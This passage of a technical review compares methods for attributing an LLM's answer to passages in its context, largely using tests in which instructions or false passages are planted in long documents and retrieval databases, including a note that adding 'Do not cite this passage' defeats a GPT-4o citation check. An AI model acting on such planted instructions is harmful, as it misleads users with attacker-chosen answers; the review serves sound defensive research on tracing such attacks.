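A model can flag a planted fact as false even when the passage reads smoothly. In about a quarter of the records that Abbas and colleagues collected from Qwen2.5-14B, the answer included the planted value, the value from the model's memory, and an objection to the source. The five other models produced such answers less than 1% of the time. These answers draw on both the passage and the model's memory, so they should form a separate group.

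A correctly planted passage can also be labelled using a different definition of responsibility from the one a method measures. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a prediction can have more than one correct explanation. Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest sets of inputs sufficient for the prediction, give different ones. When *TracLLM* and Wang and colleagues plant five copies of a claim, they label all five as responsible because each can produce the answer. Leave-one-out scores poorly against these labels, even though it correctly finds that no single copy is necessary.

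A fairer test gives each planted passage two labels, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. The researcher can then judge leave-one-out by the necessity label and single-passage scores by the sufficiency label. Attention and gradient scores don't directly measure either property, so comparing them with both labels makes sense.

Even good labels cover only some kinds of influence. The confirmation step keeps questions where the planted text almost entirely determines the answer, and Sun and colleagues likewise limit their tests to short answers with one dominant source. A method that detects only large effects could do well on such tests and still misjudge a summary that draws a little from each of ten passages. Researchers could test for this by planting hints of different strengths, measuring how much each one changes the answer's probability, and checking whether hints that cause larger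 changes get higher scores.

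## What tests with planted passages found

Three sets of tests, all from 2025, compare attention, gradient and perturbation scores on prompts with a planted cause. The tests differ in the models used, the kind of text planted and the measure of success, and their results conflict for some methods.

### Five copies of the same cause

*TracLLM* and Wang and colleagues both ran their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B, with five planted texts per question. They planted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer in long documents from three datasets: MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts; NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories; and QMSum, which asks for summaries of meetings. The average document length ranged across the datasets from 10,614 to 18,409 words, or about 106 to 184 passages of 100 words. For NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, they planted false passages in databases of 2.7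 to 8.8 million texts and gave the model the 50 best matches. They then used each attribution method to select five passages.

The table shows each method's precision. The last column is the average time in seconds per answer on MuSiQue.

| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
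| Gradient norm | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 192.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 455.9 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 410.7 |
| Plain attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.1 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| Single-passage | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 4.2 |
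| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 21.7 |

The first row is an estimate based on the share of passages that count as planted, which is about 6 in 113 on MuSiQue. The papers don't report this row.

The gradient norm was barely better than chance on the long documents. Passage length can't explain this, because all the passages had 100 words. Both papers attribute it to noise in the gradients. The higher precision on HotpotQA is hard to interpret because the retrieved passages vary in length and the method adds up the scores of all their tokens. The planted passages may have ranked higher there because they were longer.

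Leave-one-out did poorly because the planted passage had five copies. Suppose any one copy is enough to cause the wrong answer, and the model gives that answer with a probability of 0.950. Removing one copy might lower the probability to 0.949. Removing an irrelevant passage can easily change it by as much, and MuSiQue has more than 100 irrelevant passages that could rank in the top five instead of the copies. Leave-one-out should do much better with only one planted passage, but the main comparison doesn't include that case.

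Copies cause similar trouble in unaltered documents. Yuan and colleagues examined a procedure that masks each part of a page, picks the part whose removal most reduces the answer's probability, and discards ambiguous cases. It kept 68% of the questions whose answer had no copy on the page, but only 37% of the 30 questions whose answer had one.

The results for Shapley values depend heavily on how many orders the researchers sampled. If any one copy is enough, only the first copy in each order gets credit. With five copies and five random orders, the chance that a given copy comes first at least once is

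1 − (4/5)⁵ = 0.67

which is very close to the measured precision of 0.68 on MuSiQue. With 20 orders the chance rises to 0.99, and *TracLLM* reports a precision of 0.95 for that setting. The cost was 1,876 seconds per answer. ContextCite has a related problem. A copy changes the answer only when the other four are missing, which happens in about one run in 16.

Single-passage scores suit this test because each copy is sufficient on its own. They are also faster to compute than leave-one-out, which needs the same number of runs but took 46 times as long on MuSiQue because each run includes all the passages but one.

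AT2, which learns how much each attention head should count, beat plain attention by 0.10 to 0.14 on the planted instructions but lost by 0.09 to 0.24 on the false passages. Wang and colleagues suspect that the useful heads differ between tasks, which fits this result. Passage length could also explain it, since AT2 sums attention while the plain version averages it. Only the retrieved passages varied in length. Running AT2 with averaging would show which explanation is right.

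### Does the best method really win?

Each paper's method came first in its own comparison. The two papers aren't independent, because they share three authors and most of their figures for the older methods are identical.

TracLLM's lead over single-passage scores is also small. It was largest on MS MARCO, at 0.04. On MuSiQue the two tied at 0.94, although TracLLM took 96 times as long. AttnTrace has a clearer advantage, especially on HotpotQA, where it scored 0.95 and the best older method scored 0.80.

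Some of that advantage could come from the labels. Increasing the number of orders for Shapley values from 10 to 20 on the retrieval datasets raised precision only to 0.89, 0.78 and 0.76, so sampling error isn't the main limit on precision there. Perhaps some of the planted passages had little effect on the answer. The labels would still count them as responsible, so a perturbation score would lose precision by correctly ranking them low. Attention might still rank them high because they resemble the planted passages that did have an effect.

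Ranking passages by how many words they share with the question could also do very well at finding the planted passages. Each planted instruction contains the question, and the false passages start with it so that the search step will retrieve them. Neither main comparison includes this simpler method as a baseline, so we can't tell how much of AttnTrace's precision comes from detecting influence and how much from detecting the repeated question.

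Removing the passages that a method identifies is a useful check on it. With three planted texts per question, removing the five passages TracLLM ranked highest cut how often the model gave the planted answer from 77% to 3% on MuSiQue and from 50% to 7% on NQ. On HotpotQA the rate fell to 19%, close to the rate with nothing planted. So the five passages usually included whatever caused the wrong answer, though this doesn't show that all five mattered.

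*TracLLM* also includes a test in which GPT-4o had to cite the passages that supported the planted answer. Its precision was 0.88 on both NQ and HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, that is higher than every score in the table except AttnTrace's. But precision fell to 0.50 on NQ and 0.55 on HotpotQA when the researchers added "Do not cite this passage" to the planted texts, which an attacker could easily do.

### One copy, or two passages that work together

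*TracLLM* tested two methods on prompts with only one planted text and averaged the results over three datasets. When the text was a false passage, single-passage scores ranked it in the top five 78% of the time, and the TracLLM method did so 92% of the time. When it was an instruction, the figures were 84% and 93%. TracLLM gives each passage the highest of its single-passage, leave-one-out and Shapley scores, after scaling. Its advantage here probably comes partly from leave-one-out, which works well when nothing else in the prompt can cause the answer.

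Single-passage scores fail when two passages cause the answer only in combination. *TracLLM* tested this with two pairs of texts described earlier. The first pair is the attack that relies on Bob's favourite phrase, changed here to "No idea." In the second, one text tells the model which source to follow. GPT-4o-mini gave the planted answer 65% of the time with the first pair and 75% of the time with the second.

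| Recall in the top five | Bob's phrase | Two sources |
|---|---|---|
| Single-passage | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| TracLLM | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The test's design may exaggerate the gap in two ways. GPT-4o-mini's probabilities weren't available, so the researchers used BLEU scores to compare newly generated answers with the original. A passage that raised the planted answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.14 would usually leave the generated answer unchanged and get no credit. "No idea" is also a natural response when a passage doesn't contain the answer, so many irrelevant passages could have scored well by accident.

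Wang and colleagues repeated both tests with AttnTrace, which had a recall of 0.98 for planted instructions and 0.99 for false claims. It took 21.0 and 9.2 seconds per answer, respectively, while TracLLM took 388.5 and 150.3. They explain that attention can detect joint causes without trying combinations of passages, because the model processes both passages when it writes the answer. That seems plausible, but both passages in the false-claim test also begin with the question, so word overlap alone might identify them, and there is again no word-overlap baseline to check this.

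### Which of two passages did the model use?

Sun and colleagues gave the attribution methods a harder choice. Every passage in their tests contained a possible answer, so a method couldn't succeed just by finding answer-like text. They used five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, and four settings:

- one passage that contradicts the model's memory
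- one irrelevant passage that contains a different answer
- two passages that contradict both the model's memory and each other
- one irrelevant passage and one that contradicts the model's memory

One example question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. One passage gives Ankara, another gives Calgary, and a third, irrelevant passage places a wrestling company in Santiago. The answer shows which passage the model used, or whether it relied on memory.

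The study compared four ways of scoring tokens. Feature ablation, a perturbation score, replaced one token at a time with a padding token and measured how far the answer's logit fell. Integrated gradients started from a prompt made entirely of padding tokens and took ten steps. The attention score used only the last-layer head that contributed most to the answer.

MechLight also uses a single head, but chooses it from all the layers. For each head it computes

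S = contribution to the answer's logit − contribution to the competing answer's logit

MechLight then takes the head with the highest S and uses that head's attention weights as the token scores. If the model answered Ankara, this would be the head that most favoured Ankara over Calgary.

The researchers measured how much a method's five highest scores reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used, where 100% meant the scores made the source completely predictable. They also computed the reciprocal rank of the answer token.

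| Measure | MechLight | Feature ablation | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed: passage or memory | 16.5% | 19.8% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Uncertainty removed: which of two passages | 24.9% | 17.9% | little | little |
| Reciprocal rank: one conflicting passage | 0.345 | 0.175 | 0.310 | 0.147 |
| Reciprocal rank: two conflicting passages | 0.526 | not given | 0.436 | 0.162 |

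The reciprocal ranks for one passage are mostly medians across models and datasets, while those for two passages are averages, so the two rows aren't directly comparable. Sun and colleagues take a value around 0.33 to mean that the answer token is often among the top three, but the average could be the same if the token ranked first in only a minority of cases.

MechLight did best overall, but its scores still left about three-quarters of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used. The comparison also gives it an advantage, because MechLight requires the competing answer and selects a head according to the answer the model gave. A head that favours Ankara will often attend to the Ankara passage, so the choice of head itself creates some of the difference between cases. In ordinary use, a researcher would first have to find out the competing answer.

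*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this study, concludes that integrated gradients and attention "provide no value" for showing how a model uses its context. That is too strong for integrated gradients, which located the answer token nearly as well as MechLight when there was one conflicting passage. It was weaker at comparing passages, which the study did by averaging the ranks of each passage's tokens. If one passage's tokens rank first ("Ankara"), fourth and fifth, its average rank is 3.3. A passage whose tokens rank second and third averages 2.5 and appears more important. Ranking passages by their single highest token might have given integrated gradients a better result.

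The attention result shows only that one head in the last layer is a poor guide. MechLight also uses attention weights, and its better results suggest that the choice of head matters a great deal.

### Opposite position biases

When the passages were long, none of the four methods reliably identified the one the model had used, partly because of position bias. Attention and MechLight tended to score the earlier passage higher, while feature ablation and integrated gradients tended to score the later one higher. Swapping the two passages didn't change this pattern, so it depends on position rather than content.

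The cause is unclear. The passages come before the question, so the first passage may contain the prompt's first token, which is often an attention sink. That would raise the earlier passage's score under both attention-based methods. The later passage is next to the question, and replacing its tokens with padding may disrupt how the model processes the question, whichever passage supplied the answer. Integrated gradients could have a similar problem because its baseline is also made of padding tokens. Adding a neutral sentence before the first passage and another after the second would be a simple way to test both explanations.

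Position can't explain every disagreement between attention and removal. If attention favours the later passage and removal favours the earlier one, both results run against the methods' usual biases, so the disagreement probably has another cause.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looked for position bias in much shorter inputs of three sentences. When BERT was used to detect causal relations, the attribution methods favored the last sentence only slightly. This fits the finding that position matters more in longer contexts, though the models and tasks were different.

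The passages in Sun and colleagues' two "long" datasets probably have only about 100 words each, the same as the passages in the tests on MuSiQue. Sun and colleagues give average lengths of 704.5 and 593.1 for conflicting passages in the long datasets, Fakepedia and ConflictQA, and 37.9 and 44.8 for single passages in the short ones, World Capital and CounterFact. They don't name the unit, but it is probably characters, because a typical World Capital passage is one sentence of about 38 characters.

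Feature ablation's results varied most between datasets and were worst on the longer ones. Repetition may partly explain this. A longer passage can contain several clues to its answer, as the Newport County passage does with "Ankara, Turkey". Masking one token leaves the other clues in place, much as removing one of five planted copies leaves four.

The study also ran a deletion test, which masks each method's top tokens and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. With one conflicting passage, attention scored best of the four methods on Qwen2.5-7B and worst on Pythia-6.9B, for both datasets shown. But attention did poorly at identifying which source the model had used. Masking a method's top tokens can therefore make the answer much less likely even if those tokens don't show where the answer came from.

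### One invented fact in a long text

Zhang and colleagues planted a sentence, which gave the password to an invented place, in unrelated text. They measured the share of each method's total score that fell on the relevant text, which includes the planted sentence, the question and the general instructions. They averaged the results over positions from 10% to 90% of the way through the text.

The table shows the shares for LLaMA-2-7B. AtMan is a perturbation score that lowers the attention to a token instead of deleting it. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values for tokens.

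| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Input times gradient | 12.2% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 5.2% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| AT2 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 31.7% | 25.5% | 18.8% |

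Every method became less accurate as the text grew longer, a decline that Zhang and colleagues call a collapse. In one example, AT2 assigned much of the misplaced score to punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of".

However, most of the decline for AT2 comes from the larger number of irrelevant tokens. The first row implies that about 75 tokens were relevant at every length. If s is the share on relevant text and N is the length of the prompt, the average relevant token scores

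(s / 75) ÷ ((1 − s) / (N − 75))

times as much as the average irrelevant one. For AT2 this ratio was 3.3 at 1,000 tokens and 3.7 at 4,000, with higher values in between. So AT2 separated relevant from irrelevant tokens about as well in the longest prompt as in the shortest. On another model, Mistral-7B, the ratio rose from 3.3 at 1,000 tokens to 8.2 at 10,000.

The gradient methods did get worse on LLaMA-2-7B. The ratio for the gradient norm fell from 1.6 to 1.2. The ratio for input times gradient fell from 1.7 to 0.9, so that method scored the average relevant token slightly lower than the average irrelevant one. This agrees with the poor results for gradients on MuSiQue, but neither test included integrated gradients or MIRAGE, so these results don't rule out every gradient score.

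### Attention Bias Optimization

In Zhang and colleagues' test with three conflicting passwords, the model preferred the first, "Yin". They extended this test to develop their own method, adding a number to the match score of every token in the sentence that gave the second password, "Vin". As they increased this number, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

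Attention Bias Optimization (ABO) turns this into an attribution score:

1. Give each input token i an adjustable number αᵢ, called its attention bias.
2. Add αᵢ to that token's match score in every head and every layer. Before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, this multiplies the token's weight by e^αᵢ.
3. Adjust all the biases together, over 50 to 200 steps, to make the following quantity as small as possible: −log p(answer) + λ × Σ σ(αᵢ).
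4. Use the final biases to score the tokens.

The function σ converts any bias to a value between 0 and 1. The first part of the formula falls as the answer becomes more likely. The second part penalises high biases, so a token should keep a high bias only if extra attention to it makes the answer more likely. The constant λ sets the balance between the two parts.

This measures which tokens could promote the answer if the model attended to them more, which isn't quite the same as measuring which tokens it used. ABO could also have trouble with repeated passages. If extra attention to one copy is enough, the penalty discourages a high bias on the others, and the result may depend on the biases' random starting values. Zhang and colleagues didn't test repeated passages, but they acknowledge that results can vary between runs and that optimising each example separately takes a lot of computation.

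ABO's lead in the table is partly due to the measure. The penalty makes ABO concentrate its scores on a few tokens, and the share of total score tends to be higher when scores are concentrated. Suppose, for simplicity, that AT2 gave all the relevant tokens one score and all the irrelevant tokens another. Squaring those scores would leave the ranking the same but raise AT2's share at 4,000 tokens from 6.6% to about 21%, slightly above ABO's.

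In a test that depends only on how the methods rank tokens, the gap between them starts out smaller. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring tokens from the prompts of a question-answering dataset and measured several models' accuracy. With half the tokens gone, Qwen3-14B scored 81.7% using ABO's ranking, 81.2% using AT2's and 79.6% using the gradient norm's, compared with 45.5% for the baseline that gives every token the same score. ABO's lead was large with 95% gone, when the model scored 51.2% using its ranking, 36.2% using AT2's and 10.1% using the gradient norm's. ABO therefore seems better at picking out the few most important tokens, but the other rankings contain more information than their low shares suggest.

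### Why AT2 looks good in one test and bad in another

AT2 found planted instructions on MuSiQue with a precision of 0.87, yet it put only 6.6% of its score on the relevant text in a 4,000-token prompt. The two tests used different models and prompts, but one set of scores could produce both results.

A 4,000-token prompt might be divided into 40 passages of 100 tokens each. If each of the planted sentence's 20 tokens receives 0.15% of the total score, the sentence receives 3%. The other 3,980 tokens receive the remaining 97%, or about 0.024% each.

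| | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| Planted sentence | 3.0% |
| Passage that contains the planted sentence | 4.9% |
| Each of the other 39 passages | 2.4% |

The planted passage ranks first with twice the score of any other, even though the other passages together hold about 95% of the total. That 95% consists of thousands of tiny scores spread over many passages. In practice the irrelevant scores would be uneven, and a passage full of punctuation might score closer to the planted one.

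Precision or rank is therefore more useful than the share of total score for finding the responsible passage. The share matters more if the scores will be used to divide credit or shown to users as a heat map. In the example, the heat map would be covered in faint, meaningless highlights.

"Attention" also refers to quite different scores across the three sets of tests. The plain average over all heads had a precision of 0.72 to 0.87 with five planted copies. With conflicting passages, a single head from the last layer did poorly, while one chosen by MechLight did best. Anyone reporting that attention failed a planted test needs to specify which heads they used and how they combined them.

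### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of any of these three comparisons on the latest models. The closest evidence comes from narrower tests.

Wang and colleagues applied AttnTrace to answers from twelve models, including GPT-5, with three planted texts per question. Its recall was between 0.87 and 0.93 on MuSiQue and between 0.89 and 1.00 on NQ. For closed models, the attention weights came from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the five passages AttnTrace ranked highest reduced how often GPT-5 gave the planted answer from 60% to zero on MuSiQue, and from 42% to 4% on NQ. A small model's attention was enough here to find text that affected a much stronger model. It may not be enough for subtler influences, because the planted texts were written to work on almost any model.

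*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tests how well methods can locate planted text down to the exact characters. Earlier methods' results varied considerably with the type of attack. Text planted by the CorpusPoison attack was the easiest to locate, and text planted by GASLITE was the hardest. The paper suggests that attacks that insert obvious wording are easier to trace. All the methods did worse on MS MARCO than on NQ, as most did in the 2025 tests. The paper's own method again came first.

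Another 2026 test, by Trinh and colleagues, also uses sources with known labels and includes the newer model Qwen3-32B, but it focuses on cases where the model can already answer correctly without the sources.

*OmniTrace* (2026) offers evidence on how to combine attention heads, though it has no planted passages. Its standard method gives equal weight to the attention in a model's late layers. On MiniCPM-o 4.5, a model that accepts images as well as text, this method improved on its baseline by only a quarter as much as the perturbation methods did. A version trained on removal data closed the gap. The attention weights therefore contained the useful information, but averaging them equally had hidden it. AT2's results on the planted instructions also support this conclusion, but its results on the false passages suggest that learned weights may not work equally well everywhere.

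## Comparing methods by deletion when no cause is planted

When a model answers an ordinary question from ordinary documents, nobody knows beforehand which passage is responsible. Researchers usually grade attribution methods on such questions by removing the passages each method ranked highest and measuring how much the answer's probability falls, where a larger drop means a better grade.

Comparing methods by deletion works on any dataset and needs no planted text. But perturbation methods also use deletion to compute their scores, which gives them an advantage over attention and gradients.

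### Four deletion measures

The earlier example with three passages illustrates the measures. A and B both state the answer, C only hints at it, and the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 with all three in its context. Leave-one-out ranks the passages A, C, B, while Shapley values rank them A, B, C.

- **Top-k probability drop** is the fall in the answer's log-probability when the k highest-ranked passages go: log v(all) − log v(all except the top k).
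- **Comprehensiveness** also measures the effect of removing the top passages, usually as a plain difference in probability.
- **Sufficiency** measures how much of the answer's probability survives when the model sees only the top passages.

For k = 2, the two rankings get these results:

| | Leave-one-out (A and C) | Shapley values (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top two | 0.80 | 0.15 |
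| Top-2 drop in log-probability | 0.17 | 1.85 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Sufficiency: probability with only the top two | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness strongly favours the Shapley ranking because it removes both copies of the answer. Sufficiency slightly favours leave-one-out because C adds a little to A, while B adds nothing to it. Papers that report only one of these measures may therefore favour different methods. Some papers also report how much a removal lowers the probability, while others report the probability that remains, so a high comprehensiveness score can be good or bad.

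The fourth measure, the **linear datamodeling score**, uses the whole ranking. The researcher removes random sets of passages and, for each set, adds up the scores of the passages that remain. This sum is the method's prediction. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. The table includes a made-up attention method that scores A, B and C at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5.

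| Passages kept | Actual probability | Leave-one-out sum | Shapley sum | Attention sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| B and C | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | | **0.90** | **1.00** | **0.50** |

Leave-one-out scores 0.90 even though it predicts that C alone would do better than B alone, when the true probabilities are 0.15 for C and 0.80 for B. The score uses only ranks, so this serious error counts only as a swap of two adjacent ranks.

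### Results for ContextCite and AT2

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score to compare ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention and the gradient norm. They also included a baseline that ignores the answering model and ranks sentences by their similarity in meaning to the answer. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA, and CNN DailyMail (news stories to summarise). They scored each sentence of a response separately, and removed the one, three or five highest-ranked sentences of the context.

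ContextCite matched or beat every baseline with only 32 runs of the model per response. Leave-one-out needs far more on TyDi QA, because it uses one run per sentence and the average article has about 166 sentences. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. The more elaborate methods, attention rollout and input times gradient, did worse than average attention and the gradient norm.

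The 2025 paper on AT2, also by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, used the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score on 400 examples from each of four datasets: CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm, and did about as well as ContextCite's procedure with many runs. Average attention again did badly on the Phi model. AT2 had the same advantage when it traced the final answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to sentences in the model's written reasoning.

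Both papers therefore suggest that average attention works on some models but not others. Because of how the measures work, they can't show that removal methods are better than attention in general.

### Why removal methods have an advantage

Exact leave-one-out can't lose on the top-1 drop. If a method ranks passage i first, its drop is

log v(all) − log v(all except i)

Leave-one-out gives its top rank to the passage with the largest v(all) − v(all except i). Since v(all) is the same for every passage, this is the passage whose removal leaves the lowest v(all except i) and so causes the largest drop. Other methods can at best tie with it. In the example, leave-one-out picks A, for a drop of 0.10, and the attention method picks C, for a drop of 0.05. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and call leave-one-out an "oracle" for k = 1.

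The guarantee doesn't extend beyond that case. When k is 2, leave-one-out does much worse than Shapley values in the example because it never removes A and B together.

ContextCite has a similar advantage on the linear datamodeling score. Its scores are the weights wᵢ that make b + Σ wᵢzᵢ best fit the answer's log-odds across random removals, where zᵢ shows whether passage i is present. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between Σ wᵢzᵢ and the answer's probability across new random removals. Neither converting probabilities to log-odds nor dropping b changes the rank order, so ContextCite is fitted to nearly the same quantity that the score measures. The differences are that ContextCite minimises squared error instead of maximising a rank correlation, and that the score uses new removals.

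AT2's training goal is even closer to the test. Training maximises the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between predicted effects and log-odds over random removals, while the linear datamodeling score, used in the test, measures the correlation between their ranks. The paper explicitly uses removals as the ground truth for both training and evaluation.

Fitting a method to removals doesn't guarantee a high score. ContextCite must predict the effects of removals it wasn't fitted to, often from fewer runs than there are sentences, and it would fail if the passages' effects didn't roughly add up. AT2 must predict the effects of removals for questions it wasn't trained on. Their results show that a few runs, or attention weights with the right coefficients, can predict the effects of random removals. But average attention and gradient norms aren't fitted to removals, so their lower scores don't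 show that they are worse at finding what the model used.

The advantage can shrink when the measure changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (January 2026) includes Value Zeroing, a perturbation method that zeroes one token's representation at a time. According to the paper, Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper limit in deletion tests that measure the change in probability. This is strictly true only when a single token is removed, but it explains why the method should do well. The paper's experiments instead measured how often deleting the top tokens changed a classifier's decision. Value Zeroing still came first on Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.286 against 0.276 for last-layer attention, but attention came first on Mistral-7B, with 0.302 against 0.283.

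### When removal is the right standard

Cohen-Wang and colleagues have a reasonable defence. Contributive attribution is about causes, and removing a cause should change the response. On this view, a score should measure the removal effect, so a method that measures it directly should do best.

The defence holds when the user's question is about removal. For example, someone who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know what the model will do without certain passages, and should prefer the method that predicts this best. The defence also holds when comparing methods that don't use removal, since none of them has a built-in advantage on a deletion test.

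Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared attention and gradient scores on SQuAD v2.0, a dataset of questions about short paragraphs. They replaced the embeddings of a paragraph's top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured the probability of the correct answer, then repeated the test with only those tokens kept. The table gives summary scores for Llama-3.1-8B over different numbers of tokens.

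| Method | Top tokens removed (lower is better) | Only top tokens kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| Plain gradient | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Input times gradient | 34.1 | 63.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 17.9 | 79.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 22.0 | 82.0 |
| Average attention | 17.1 | 89.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 17.7 | 92.5 |

Plain gradients did no better than a random order, much like the gradient norm in the tests with planted instructions. Integrated gradients did nearly as well as average attention when the top tokens were removed, but did worse when only those tokens were kept. The paper's own method, which traces the answer's logit back through a simplified version of the model, did best overall.

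The defence is circular when the dispute is between removal and another method. Suppose a model read a date from passage B, while passage A stated the same date. Attention ranks B first and leave-one-out ranks A first. Removing B changes little because the model can read A instead, so leave-one-out scores better on top-1 drop, as it would whichever passage the model had read. The measure can't settle whether attention is right about B, because it measures only the effect of removal.

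The definition also doesn't specify which removals count. Removing one passage, removing the top five together and removing half at random could all be described as tests of causation, but the first favours leave-one-out, the second Shapley values and the third ContextCite.

### Grading the methods on something else

One way to test for circularity is to evaluate the same scores by deletion and by a measure that doesn't use removal. Walker and Ewetz did this with maths word problems, inserting copies of the sentence "Unrelated sentence." and treating the original sentences as relevant. For the deletion test, they removed sentences in order of score and measured the area under the curve of the answer's probability, where a smaller area is better. The second measure, coverage, is the share of relevant sentences that received roughly their fair portion of the total score.

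The table compares a perturbation method, which replaces one sentence at a time, with integrated gradients. Neither uses the paper's extra step for influence that passes through the answer.

| Model | Deletion area: perturbation | Deletion area: gradients | Coverage: perturbation | Coverage: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.289 | 0.257 | 0.237 | 0.551 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.285 | 0.429 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
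| Qwen 3 4B | 0.238 | 0.310 | 0.191 | 0.382 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.582 |

On the Llama models, the same method scores better on both deletion and coverage. On the Qwen models, perturbation scores better on deletion, while gradients score much better on coverage. Circularity may partly explain this difference, since the perturbation method and the deletion test both replace sentences with the same end-of-text token.

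But coverage is also biased, against methods that correctly find one sentence more important than the others. A sentence counts as covered only if its share of the total score is between half and one and a half times an equal share. If three relevant sentences received 70%, 20% and 10% of the score, only the second would count, and coverage would be 0.33 even though no irrelevant sentence received anything.

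For a more practical test in the AT2 paper, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the top-ranked passages for 4,000 HotpotQA questions, had the model answer again, and checked the new answers against the correct ones. Pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with ContextCite's procedure at 32 runs. AT2 wasn't trained on correctness, so this result is less circular than its deletion results. However, the test measures how well a method finds passages that help the model, which isn't always the same as finding the source of its answer. If a misleading passage caused a wrong answer, a good attribution method would rank that passage first, and keeping it would probably preserve the mistake.

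### A sentence-level comparison from August 2026

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, tested all three families on whole sentences. They gave models a list of facts about a person and asked for a short biography. Each method selected the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The model then wrote a new biography without those facts, and a separate language model judged whether the new text still implied the original sentence.

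Rezaee and colleagues chose this measure because they consider token probabilities circular for methods that compute scores from them. The choice changes which of two methods scores higher. On Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how much better the output sentence survived with the selected facts than without them. A baseline that matches words between the facts and the sentence had an advantage of 0.73 when they measured survival by token probability but only 0.06 when they measured it by implication. Their own method, a small network trained to imitate the model's behaviour, scored 0.12 by token probability and 0.11 by implication.

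The results for Gemma-2-9B show how strongly the new text still implied the original sentence after the selected facts were gone. Lower is better.

| Method | Implication after removal |
|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.859 |
| Attention rollout | 0.859 |
| Random selection | 0.814 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.656 |
| Input times gradient | 0.636 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.588 |
| The paper's own method | 0.572 |
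| LIME | 0.547 |

LIME, which fits a linear model to random removals much as ContextCite does, ranked first even though the measure no longer used token probabilities. This is some evidence that its success isn't purely circular, but the test still removes facts, so it only partly avoids the problem.

The attention results are probably not very informative about attention, because the study removed every sentence with a score above zero and attention weights are always above zero. Under that rule, both attention methods would select every fact and leave the model with none, which would explain why the two methods have the same score.

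The score for an empty list should then be low, but it could be high because the measure compares only implication with contradiction and leaves out the judge's verdict of "neutral". If a vague new biography gets 93% neutral, 6% implication and 1% contradiction, its score is 0.06/0.07, or 0.86. The comparison would have been fairer if every method had selected the same number of facts.

### Unusual inputs

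Removal can create unusual inputs, so a fall in the answer's probability may partly reflect damage to the prompt rather than missing information. The damage differs across the studies above, because ContextCite's tests delete sentences, Walker and Ewetz replace them with end-of-text tokens, and Jantsch and colleagues set token embeddings to zero.

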